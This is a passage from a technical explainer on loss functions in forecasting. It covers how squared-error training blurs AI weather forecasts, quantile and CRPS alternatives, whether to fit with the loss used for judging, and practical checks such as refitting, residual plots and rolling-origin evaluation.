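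which is lowest at $s = \rho$. If the correlation is 0.5, forecasts that vary as much as the real weather have an MSE of 1, no better than forecasting the average every day. Forecasts that vary half as much have an MSE of 0.75. Correlation falls with lead time, and it falls fastest for small features, so a model trained on MSE learns to flatten those most.

One study measured blurring in GraphCast, a neural network from Google DeepMind that forecasts the global weather six hours at a time on a grid with points about 28 km apart. Five days ahead, its forecasts had lost a quarter of the energy that real weather has in patterns 1,250 km long, and more in most shorter patterns. *WeatherBench 2* (2023), a benchmark for such models, had already found excessive blurring at long lead times, and winds, rain and cyclones that were too weak.

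To remove the incentive, Subich and colleagues rewrote the squared error as

$$(s - 1)^2 + 2s(1 - \rho)$$

The second part penalizes poor correlation, but a model can reduce the penalty by shrinking $s$. They replaced the factor $s$ with the larger of $s^2$ and 1, so shrinking $s$ no longer helps and its best value is 1. Their loss makes this change separately for patterns of each size. They then continued training GraphCast with this loss, starting with single steps and extending to 12 steps, or three days. This took 26 GPU-days, compared with about a GPU-year to train a model of similar size from scratch.

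On forecasts for 2022, the retrained model no longer lost energy at small scales. Its reported effective resolution was 160 km, compared with 1,250 km for the original, but the two figures measure different failures. The retrained model has too much variation below 160 km, while the original had too little below 1,250 km. In five-day forecasts of Hurricane Ian, both versions placed the storm within about 125 km of its true position, but the original made it far too weak. Over the summer's tropical cyclones, the new loss removed most of the bias towards weak storms and left the position errors unchanged.

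They also repeated the extra training with ordinary MSE and MAE, which rules out the extra training as the cause. Both versions still blurred small features, though the MAE version blurred them somewhat less at intermediate scales. But when they scored groups of forecasts started at different times, the MAE version did slightly better than the new loss on wind and humidity five days ahead. The new loss also made short-range rain forecasts worse, because the theory behind it doesn't allow for rainfall being patchy and never negative. A forecast that keeps its full variation is one plausible future and no longer estimates the mean, so it is the wrong input for a budget or an average.

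### Longer training paths

Training on longer paths usually lowers a weather model's errors at long range, but under MSE it also makes the blurring worse, because the later steps on the path are the least predictable. When Subich and colleagues extended the training of a coarser GraphCast from one step to 12, blurring increased at the longer lead times.

Brenowitz, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Probabilistic Benchmark for AI Weather Models*, argue that some reported progress comes from forecasts moving closer to the average. They grouped nine forecasts for the same moment, started 12 hours apart, into an ensemble, a set of forecasts meant to cover the range of possible outcomes. GraphCast, which was trained on long forecast paths, had lower errors on single forecasts than Pangu-Weather, another neural network, but the two were almost level as ensembles. GraphCast's nine forecasts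 differed too little from one another. At very long range, where the correlation $\rho$ between forecast and outcome is zero, a forecast with realistic variation has an MSE of 2, in units of the weather's variance, and the average has an MSE of 1. A model can therefore cut its root mean squared error by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ without predicting the weather any better.

In *Analyzing and Exploring Training Recipes for Large-Scale Transformer-Based Weather Prediction* (2024), training on several steps reduced sharpness and spread. Even so, the model trained on eight steps had better ensemble scores than the one-step model at every lead time for all three variables tested.

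### Quantiles for heavy rain

Forecasting the extremes separately with the quantile loss is one way to keep them. In the three-day example, any quantile above 67% is 10 mm for every day, so the storm appears in the forecast again.

van Nieuwkoop and Mehrkanoon (2026), in *Beyond MSE*, tried this on rainfall radar over the Netherlands. Their network takes 90 minutes of radar maps and forecasts the next hour in five-minute steps. They trained the same design with MSE, with MAE and with a weighted sum of quantile losses for the 50%, 90% and 95% quantiles, on 5,734 sequences from 2016 to 2018, and tested it on 1,557 from 2019. All the sequences end with rain over at least half of the map. For rain of at least 10 mm an hour, the results were:

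| Forecast | Heavy rain detected | Heavy-rain forecasts that were false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| MSE | 7% | 76% |
| MAE | 11% | 68% |
| Median, from quantile training | 14% | 65% |
| 90% quantile | 46% | 79% |
| 95% quantile | 56% | 83% |

The MSE model missed 93% of the heavy rain. The 90% quantile forecast caught over six times as much of it, and only a slightly larger share of its warnings were false alarms.

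The median forecast from quantile training also had an 8.6% lower test MSE than the network trained on MSE. This is surprising, since the mean should give the lowest MSE. Van Nieuwkoop and Mehrkanoon suggest that learning the upper quantiles helps the network find better features. But they also tuned the weights of the quantile losses to lower the median forecast's MSE on validation data, and the MSE model had no such tuning. They trained each version five times and tested only the best run, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The difference in heavy-rain detection is much too large for these doubts to matter.

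Quantile training adds little computation, because the network only needs one extra output map for each quantile. However, a quantile map does not show a possible future. In the three-day example, the 90% quantiles add up to 30 mm, although only 10 mm will fall.

### Scores for whole distributions

A model can instead produce an ensemble and learn from a score for the whole set. The most common choice is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). For $M$ forecasts $x_1, \dots, x_M$ and an outcome $y$,

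$$\text{CRPS} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_j |x_j - y| \;-\; \frac{1}{2M^2}\sum_j\sum_k |x_j - x_k|$$

The first part of the CRPS is the average absolute error of the ensemble members, and the second lowers the loss when the members differ from one another. With a single forecast, the second part is zero, so the CRPS equals the absolute error.

Suppose an ensemble has three members, each placing the 10 mm storm on a different one of the three days. Its score is 4.44 (6.67 − 2.22) on the wet day and 1.11 (3.33 − 2.22) on each dry day, an average of 2.22. Three identical forecasts of no rain average 3.33, and three identical forecasts of 3.3 mm a day average 4.44. The model therefore does best by keeping the storm at full size and varying the day.

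Computing limits restrict training to a few members, and with two the formula rewards spread too little. The fair CRPS corrects this by dividing by $2M(M-1)$ instead of $2M^2$. But if one of two members equals the outcome exactly, the fair score is zero wherever the other one is. Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024), in *AIFS-CRPS*, therefore trained a weather model at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) on a blend of 95% fair and 5% ordinary CRPS.

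They compared 50-member forecasts from February to September 2024 with the centre's physics-based ensemble. For most variables in the lower and middle atmosphere, the new model's scores were 5% to 20% better. Its members kept realistic detail ten days ahead, while the forecasts of an earlier version trained on MSE had visibly blurred. The new model was worse than the physics-based ensemble in the stratosphere, and its rainfall forecasts were better for about eight days and worse after that. It was trained on CRPS, but its ensemble mean also had a lower squared error. In an outside check, Bonte and Vannitsem (2026), in *Multivariate phase-space interpretation of ensemble forecasts*, took 100 forecasts of one pressure variable from late 2025 and found that the two ensembles represented the size and structure of the forecast error about equally well.

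The CRPS is calculated separately for each place and time, so it cannot detect whether a member's forecasts form a realistic sequence. Suppose the three members were replaced with one that forecasts 10 mm on all three days and two that forecast none. Each day would still have one forecast of 10 and two of 0, so the score would still be 2.22, although no member would resemble the real weather. Scoring the three-day total as well would show the difference, since the original members all give the correct 10 mm and the replacements give 30, 0 and 0.

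Lang, Leutbecher and Maciel (2025), in *A multi-scale loss formulation for learning a probabilistic model*, correct the ECMWF model by smoothing each map, then scoring the smoothed map and the remaining detail separately. On daily forecasts for 2019, this removed most of the spurious small-scale ripples that the original loss had left in smooth fields, and skill stayed the same. Scoring two scales added very little computation to training.

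*Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) describes FGN, a Google DeepMind model trained on the fair CRPS with two members at a time. The network's design forces distant places to vary together, because only 32 random numbers per step drive all 87 million output values. FGN's CRPS was on average 6.5% better than that of GenCast, the company's previous model, and its forecasts of regional averages were also better. Some humidity maps showed faint honeycomb patterns, and the team had to replace one training run that produced unstable forecasts.

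These models take a lot of computing to train. The quarter-degree version of AIFS-CRPS took about seven days on 128 GPUs, with only two ensemble members to save money, and each of FGN's four networks took 490 days of computing on Google's own chips. *IRENE* (2026), a rainfall model for Italy, uses ten members at every training step. Less computing can be enough, though. *Sonny-ENS* (2026) needed 2.7 GPU-days, against 160 or more for models with a quarter-degree grid. It also trained on several steps at a time. Without this, errors in one tropical pressure field were 146% higher after 15 days.

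Forecasting takes less computation than training. AIFS-CRPS produces one 15-day ensemble member in about four minutes on a single GPU. FGN is eight times as fast as GenCast, which starts from random noise and needs many passes through the network for each forecast step.

An ensemble is also harder to use for people who want one number or one map. Averaging the three members for the stormy days gives 3.3 mm a day again. A single member keeps the storm, but its expected MSE is twice that of the average.

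## Whether to fit with the measure the forecast is judged by, and how to test the choice

In van Nieuwkoop and Mehrkanoon's Dutch rainfall experiment, the network trained on quantile losses had a lower test MSE than the one trained on MSE. This goes against the usual advice to fit a model with the same loss used to judge its forecasts. Granger argued for that approach in 1969 and Weiss in 1996, as Hansen and Dumitrescu recount in *Parameter Estimation with Out-of-Sample Objective* (2013).

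The reason for this advice is that, if the process behind the data does not change, the average loss on past data approaches the expected loss on future data as data accumulate. The parameters that minimize the average past loss therefore approach those that minimize the expected future loss, even if the model is misspecified. Fitting with a different loss may lead to different parameters, and more data will not correct the difference. For the five months of sales, the MSE fit has an MAE a third higher than the MAE fit's, and it would still be a third higher with a thousand months in the same proportions.

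Ignoring the advice also leads to unfair comparisons. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022), a tutorial on testing forecasts, describes papers whose authors trained their own method on absolute error and all its competitors on squared error, then compared them by MAE.

Tests of the advice to fit a model with the same loss used to judge its forecasts have given mixed results, according to an earlier draft of Hansen and Dumitrescu's paper. Weiss and Andersen found in 1984 that the fitting method could greatly affect the forecasts of a standard family of time-series models. A 2001 study of option pricing favoured using the same loss, but a 2007 study of models of financial volatility found no systematic gain.

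### When maximum likelihood does better

With limited data, the precision of a fit matters as well as the value it approaches as the data grow. Under normal noise, for example, the mean and the median are equal, but the sample mean is a more precise estimate than the sample median. A modeller who knows the noise is normal should therefore fit with the MSE even if a manager will judge the forecasts by MAE.

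In the general version of this method, the modeller first estimates the whole predictive distribution by maximum likelihood, then calculates the best forecast for the judging loss from that distribution. Suppose a shop wants to run out of stock on only 1% of days, and so needs the 99% quantile of daily demand. It can fit the quantile directly with the quantile loss, or it can assume normal demand, estimate the mean and standard deviation, and add 2.33 standard deviations to the mean. If demand is normal, large-sample formulas imply that the two-step forecast needs only about 27 days of data to be as precise as a direct fit to 100 days. The direct fit is less precise because it depends on the few busiest days.

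If demand follows a Laplace distribution instead, the true 99% quantile is 2.77 standard deviations above the mean. The two-step forecast is then too low however many days the shop records, and the shop runs out on about 1.9% of days. By the same formulas, the two-step forecast is still closer to the truth on average than the direct fit until the shop has roughly 200 days of data, after which the direct fit is better.

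Hansen and Dumitrescu prove that when the likelihood is correct, the two-step method is at least as good in large samples as any other fit in a broad class, including the direct one. To measure the difference, they simulated forecasts under an asymmetric loss called LinEx. For an outcome that exceeds the forecast by $e$, the loss is

$$L_c(e) = \frac{\exp(ce) - ce - 1}{c^2}$$

With $c = 1$, the loss is 4.39 when the outcome is 2 units above the forecast and 1.14 when it is 2 units below. As $c$ approaches zero, the loss becomes half the squared error. The best forecast of a normally distributed quantity is its mean plus $c/2$ times its variance, so the two-step method only has to estimate the mean and the variance. Fitting directly with the loss gives the logarithm of the average of $\exp(cy)$, divided by $c$. With $c = 2$, an observation three standard deviations above the mean adds about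 400 times as much to that average as an observation at the mean, so a few high values determine the fit.

The table gives the extra loss caused by estimation error under the two-step method, divided by the extra loss under the direct fit. Numbers below 1 favour the two-step method. The data are normal, so the likelihood is correct:

| Asymmetry $c$ | 100 observations | 1,000 observations | Large-sample limit |
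|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (squared error) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| 2.5 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.05 |

Under squared error both methods give the sample mean, so neither does better. The ratios also make the gain look bigger than it is. With 100 observations and $c = 2$, the extra loss per forecast is 0.015 for the two-step method and 0.027 for the direct fit, but even the best possible forecast has an expected loss of 0.5.

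Hansen and Dumitrescu then drew the data from a slightly skewed distribution with heavier tails, while the two-step method still assumed normal data. Each sample had a million observations. The first column is their index of how far the distribution departs from the normal:

| Departure from normal | Ratio, $c = 0$ | Ratio, $c = 1$ | Ratio, $c = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.49 |
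| 1 | 1.00 | 1.42 | 1.24 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 9.49 | 17.6 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 57.0 | 119 |

The two-step method loses its advantage at a small departure from its assumption and then does far worse than the direct fit. The more asymmetric the loss, the more the two-step method gains when the assumption is right and the more it loses when the assumption is badly wrong. Here too the absolute amounts are small. At a departure of 4 with $c = 1$, the two-step forecast is off by 0.004, and its extra loss is about eight millionths per forecast. The ratio is large because a million observations make the direct fit almost exact. A fixed bias matters more relative to the noise in the estimate as the sample grows.

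The same trade-off applies to forecasts several steps ahead. A modeller can fit a one-step model and run it forward, or fit the forecast for the chosen horizon directly. If the model is right, running the one-step model forward is more precise, though in Hansen and Dumitrescu's simulations the advantage almost disappeared when each value was nearly equal to the one before plus noise. If the model is wrong enough, the direct fit is better, as in the growth example, where the best growth factor depended on the horizon. The paper appeared in a journal in 2022 as *How should parameter estimation be tailored to the objective?*

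The two-step method is convenient when several people use the same forecast, because one fitted distribution gives the mean for the budget, the median for a delivery promise and a high quantile for the stock level. Direct fitting needs a separate fit for each.

### Two losses for the mean can still disagree

Gneiting's advice to whoever requests a forecast was to disclose the loss or name the summary they want. Patton (2019), in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts*, argues that naming the summary is not enough. He proves that every loss consistent for the mean ranks two forecasters in the same order if three conditions hold:

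- One forecaster knows everything that the other knows.
- Neither forecaster's parameters contain estimation error.
- Both models are correctly specified.

If any one of these conditions fails, two consistent losses can rank the forecasters in opposite orders. The second condition almost never holds, because forecasters estimate their parameters from limited data.

The growth example violates the third condition. The ratio loss $y/x - \log(y/x) - 1$ is consistent for the mean, as squared error is. In a one-step fit it gives the plain average of the four monthly ratios, $g = 1.75$, while squared error gives 1.247. Each loss prefers its own fit by a wide margin:

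| Growth factor | MSE | Mean ratio loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1.247 | 395 | 0.104 |
| 1.75 | 933 | 0.040 |

In Patton's example, the outcome is the square of an input plus noise, and the forecaster wrongly fits a straight line. The input is normally distributed with mean 1 and variance 1. Three losses that are all consistent for the mean give different lines. Squared error gives a slope of 2, a loss that puts more weight on errors at low forecasts gives a slope of 1, and one that puts more weight on errors at high forecasts gives a slope of 4. At an input of 3, where the true mean is 9, the lines with slopes 1, 2 and 4 forecast 3.75, 6 and 9. At an input of 0, where the true mean is 0, the steepest line forecasts −3.

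Estimation error alone can also reverse a ranking. Patton simulated a slow-moving series similar to US inflation and compared a forecast from the correct model, with parameters estimated from the last 100 observations, with one that repeated the last value. Repeating the last value had the lower squared error, but the estimated model did better under losses that penalize errors very unevenly. For actual US inflation, Federal Reserve staff forecasts had a lower squared error than a survey of professional forecasters, which in turn beat a survey of consumers. These rankings changed when Patton used losses for the mean that penalize errors in one direction more heavily.

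Patton concludes that anyone who requests a forecast should name one loss, so that forecasters can fit with it. Like Hansen and Dumitrescu, he cautions that with limited data a precise but slightly biased fit may still score better on that loss than a fit that uses it.

### How much the choice matters in practice

Several large studies have found that the choice makes little difference. *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures* reports that the measure barely changed the ranking of methods. It also reports only small discrepancies in accuracy when the fitting loss differed from the judging measure, especially when both were of the same type, such as two percentage errors.

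Makridakis and Hibon (1991), in *Exponential smoothing*, tested the fitting loss directly. Exponential smoothing forecasts a weighted average of past values, with weights that shrink with age. Holt's version adds a straight-line trend, and the damped version makes that trend flatten out. They fitted all three to 1,001 series with five losses and scored the forecasts on later data. The table gives the average MAPE on that data, using the most common way of setting the starting values:

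| Loss used for fitting | Simple smoothing | Holt's trend | Damped trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 16.9% | 19.8% | 16.9% |
| MAPE | 16.9% | 19.9% | 16.8% |
| Median percentage error | 16.9% | 21.6% | 17.4% |
| MSE | 17.0% | 19.8% | 17.0% |
| Cubed error | 17.0% | 20.3% | 17.2% |

Fitting with the MAPE did not reliably give the lowest MAPE, and Makridakis and Hibon found no link between the loss used for fitting and the measure on which the forecasts did well. They got similar results for simple smoothing and Holt's method on 261 series from AT&T. The main exception was Holt's method at long horizons. Eighteen months ahead, its MAPE was 34% when they fitted it with the MSE and 50% when they fitted it with the median percentage error, which ignores the size of the larger half of the errors.

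Fildes and Makridakis (1988), in *Forecasting and loss functions*, argued that fitting a model with the measure used to judge its forecasts is impractical because a single forecast has many uses. They also saw little evidence that doing so would change how methods compare.

Hydrological models can be just as insensitive to the choice of loss. *Loss functions arising from the index of agreement* fitted a daily river-flow model, GR4J, to ten French river basins with squared error and with two alternatives that divide the squared error by measures of how far the forecasts and observations spread around the observed mean. On the fitting years, 2000 to 2008, the alternatives raised the MSE by 0.6% to 4.4% across the basins. On the test years, 2009 to 2018, one of them had a lower MSE than the squared-error fit in seven of the ten basins. The fitted flows for one basin in 2018 were nearly indistinguishable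 on a graph.

### Why the growth example is different

The eightfold gap between the one-step forecasts in the growth example is compatible with these studies, because the example combines several conditions that the studies mostly lacked.

The first is a weak match between the model and the data. In a straight-line fit, the slope under squared error equals the correlation between input and output multiplied by the ratio of their standard deviations. One of the two alternative losses from the hydrological study gives the ratio alone. At a correlation of 0.97 the two slopes differ by 3%, but at 0.5 the second is twice the first. In the study's simulated data with a weak link, where the true slope was 0.6, squared error gave 0.9 and the alternatives gave 12.5 and 19.8. Rainfall and evaporation predict river flow well, so the three hydrological fits were close to each other.

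Compounding also widens the differences between forecasts fitted with different losses. The growth model multiplies by $g$ every month, so a twofold difference in $g$ becomes an eightfold difference in three months. A simple smoothing forecast is an average of past values and can never leave their range. On the sales of 10, 20, 40, 80 and 80, starting from the first value, fitting with any of the four losses gives the smoothing parameter that repeats the latest month, so the forecast is always 80. Holt's method continues a trend, so its errors grow with the horizon, and Makridakis and Hibon found large differences between losses with this method.

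Averages over many series can hide the few for which the choice matters. Makridakis and Hibon warn that their results come from methods run automatically and may not apply to someone carefully fitting a single series.

### Refitting and dropping points

A modeller with a single series can check whether the choice of fitting loss matters for it. The first step is to write down the judging loss and the forecast horizon before looking at any results, because otherwise it is easy to try several losses and keep the one that gives a welcome answer. *The Incredible Flexibility of Moment Matching* (2026) proves that a similar problem arises when modellers fit by matching chosen statistics of the data, such as an average. If the model is misspecified, then under mild conditions, for any parameter value picked in advance, some choice of statistics makes that value the unique best fit.

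In the growth example, $g$ under squared error is a weighted average of the ratios 2, 2, 2 and 1, so $g = 2 - w$ when the flat month has a share $w$ of the weight. A manager who wants a growth factor of 1.5 can get it by giving the flat month half the weight. If sales had doubled every month, no weights would give any value except 2. *The purpose of an estimator is what it does* (2025) proves a related result for small misspecifications. At a given standard error, the range of estimates a researcher can reach by changing the weights is proportional to the square root of a standard measure of misfit.

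The second step is to refit the model with several losses and compare the forecasts at the horizon that matters. If all of them lead to the same decision, the choice of loss can wait. If they do not, the third step is to drop one point at a time and refit. For a one-step fit, that means dropping one pair of neighbouring months:

| Pair dropped | MSE | MAE | MAPE | Maximum squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
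| None | 1.247 | 1 | 2 | 1.333 |
| 10 to 20 | 1.238 | 1 | 1 to 2 | 1.333 |
| 20 to 40 | 1.210 | 1 | 1 to 2 | 1.333 |
| 40 to 80 | 1.072 | 1 | 1 to 2 | 1.2 |
| 80 to 80 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The four losses agree only if the last pair is dropped. Dropping any other pair also leaves every value from 1 to 2 tied on the MAPE.

Dropping one point at a time can miss a problem that affects several points. If sales had stayed at 80 for one more month, there would be two flat steps, and dropping either would leave the other in place, so the MSE fit would move only from 1.14 to 1.25. With longer series it is therefore worth dropping blocks of neighbouring points too, such as each quarter or year in turn.

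### Plotting the residuals

The fourth step is to plot the residuals against time and against the level of the series. If the model is suitable, the residuals scatter around zero without a pattern, though their average need not be zero if the fit targets the median or a quantile. In the growth example, the residuals of the MSE fit grow steadily and then change sign, which random noise rarely does.

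Checking the residuals is necessary even when the losses agree. The smoothing model forecasts 80 under all four losses, but its residuals are 10, 20, 40 and 0. Only the residuals show that it was too low in every month of growth.

The sudden stop in growth suggests a model in which sales double until they reach a ceiling:

$$\text{next value} = \min(2 \times \text{this value},\; 80)$$

This gives 20, 40, 80 and 80, which matches the data exactly. If the modeller fits the growth factor and the ceiling as two parameters, all four losses give 2 and 80, so they no longer disagree once the wrong model is replaced.

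The ceiling model and the one-step MAE fit both forecast 80 units for each of the next three months. But if a new shop sells 5 units in its first month, the ceiling model forecasts 10, 20 and 40 for the next three months, while the MAE fit forecasts 5 for every later month.

An exact fit to four steps with two parameters is still weak evidence. Growth may have stopped because the market was full, because a competitor opened that month, or because the shop had only 80 units to sell. In the last case demand may have been 160, and a manager who ordered 80 units every month would keep sales from rising above 80. A forecaster cannot tell which explanation is right from the sales figures, but might be able to from the stock records.

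### Scoring on later data

The fifth step is to imitate real forecasting. The modeller fits the model to the data up to some month, forecasts the following months, then moves one month forward, refits and forecasts again. Forecasters call this rolling-origin evaluation or time series cross-validation. The forecasts should extend as far ahead as the decision requires, so a shop that orders three months ahead should score forecasts made three months ahead.

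*Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* recommends comparing every model with a simple benchmark, such as the naive forecast. For seasonal data, the benchmark should repeat the value from the same season a year earlier. Some series, including many share prices, are close to a random walk, in which each value is the previous one plus unpredictable noise. For these series, the naive forecast is the best possible, and any model that seems to beat it does so by chance.

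In the growth example there is enough data to forecast three of the months:

| Month | Sales | Growth model, any of the four losses | Naive forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| 4 | 80 | 80 | 40 |
| 5 | 80 | 160 | 80 |

The growth model has an MAE of 26.7, against 20 for the naive forecast, and its MSE is more than three times the naive forecast's. Both have a MAPE of 33%. Fitting with any of the four losses gives the same forecasts here because sales had doubled every month before the fifth. We therefore can't use this test to choose a loss, but it does show that the model fails when growth stops.

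The ceiling model forecasts the fifth month perfectly, but its ceiling of 80 came from that month. This is data leakage, the use of information that a forecaster would not have had at the time. The first real test of the model is therefore the sixth month. Leakage can also happen when someone scales or smooths the whole series, or removes outliers from it, before splitting it into fitting and test data.

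Graphs of forecasts against sales can also mislead. A naive forecast that updates every month is a copy of the series shifted by one month, so it seems to follow sales closely. Readers tend to notice the short horizontal distance between the two lines, but the error is the vertical distance. A scatter plot of forecasts against outcomes avoids this problem.

If two fitting losses lead to different forecasts, the modeller can score both on the judging loss in this test. The same test can decide between direct fitting and the two-step method, since the one with the lower loss on later data is the better choice for that series. But a handful of forecasts is too few to establish a difference of 1%, and most differences in Makridakis and Hibon's study were smaller than that. It helps to compare the two errors month by month, because a single month may explain the whole gap. A modeller who tries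 many losses should also keep a final stretch of data out of the comparison, since the loss that scores best out of many will look better than it is.

### Symptoms, causes and remedies

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Losses disagree, and dropping one point makes them agree | A mistake, a one-off event or a lasting change | Find out what happened, then correct the value or change the model |
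| Losses disagree, and no single point explains it | Skewed noise, so the losses target different summaries, or a misspecified model | Decide whether the forecast should be a mean, median or quantile, and check the residuals |
| Residuals keep the same sign for long stretches | Wrong form of model | Add the missing trend, season or ceiling |
| Residuals grow with the level | Noise that scales with the series | Divide errors by a scale from past data, or fit logarithms and correct for the low bias |
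| Forecasts add up to less than the actual total | MAE, MAPE or logarithms with skewed data | Fit with squared error |
| Forecasts of zero for slow-selling items | A median of zero, or a MAPE fit | Squared error for totals, a high quantile for stock |
| One value moves the fit a long way | An outlier under squared or maximum error, or high leverage under almost any loss | Check the value, then try Huber loss for an outlier or reduce the weight of large inputs |
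| Good one month ahead, poor several months ahead | Compounding errors or noisy inputs | Fit at the horizon that matters, and compare with a whole-path fit |
| Forecasts too smooth to include extremes | Squared error with uncertain timing | Forecast high quantiles or an ensemble |
| The score barely changes for nearby parameter values | Too little information in the data | Report a range, or share parameters between similar series |
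| No better than the naive forecast on later data | A series close to a random walk, or a model that no longer applies | Use the naive forecast until a model beats it |
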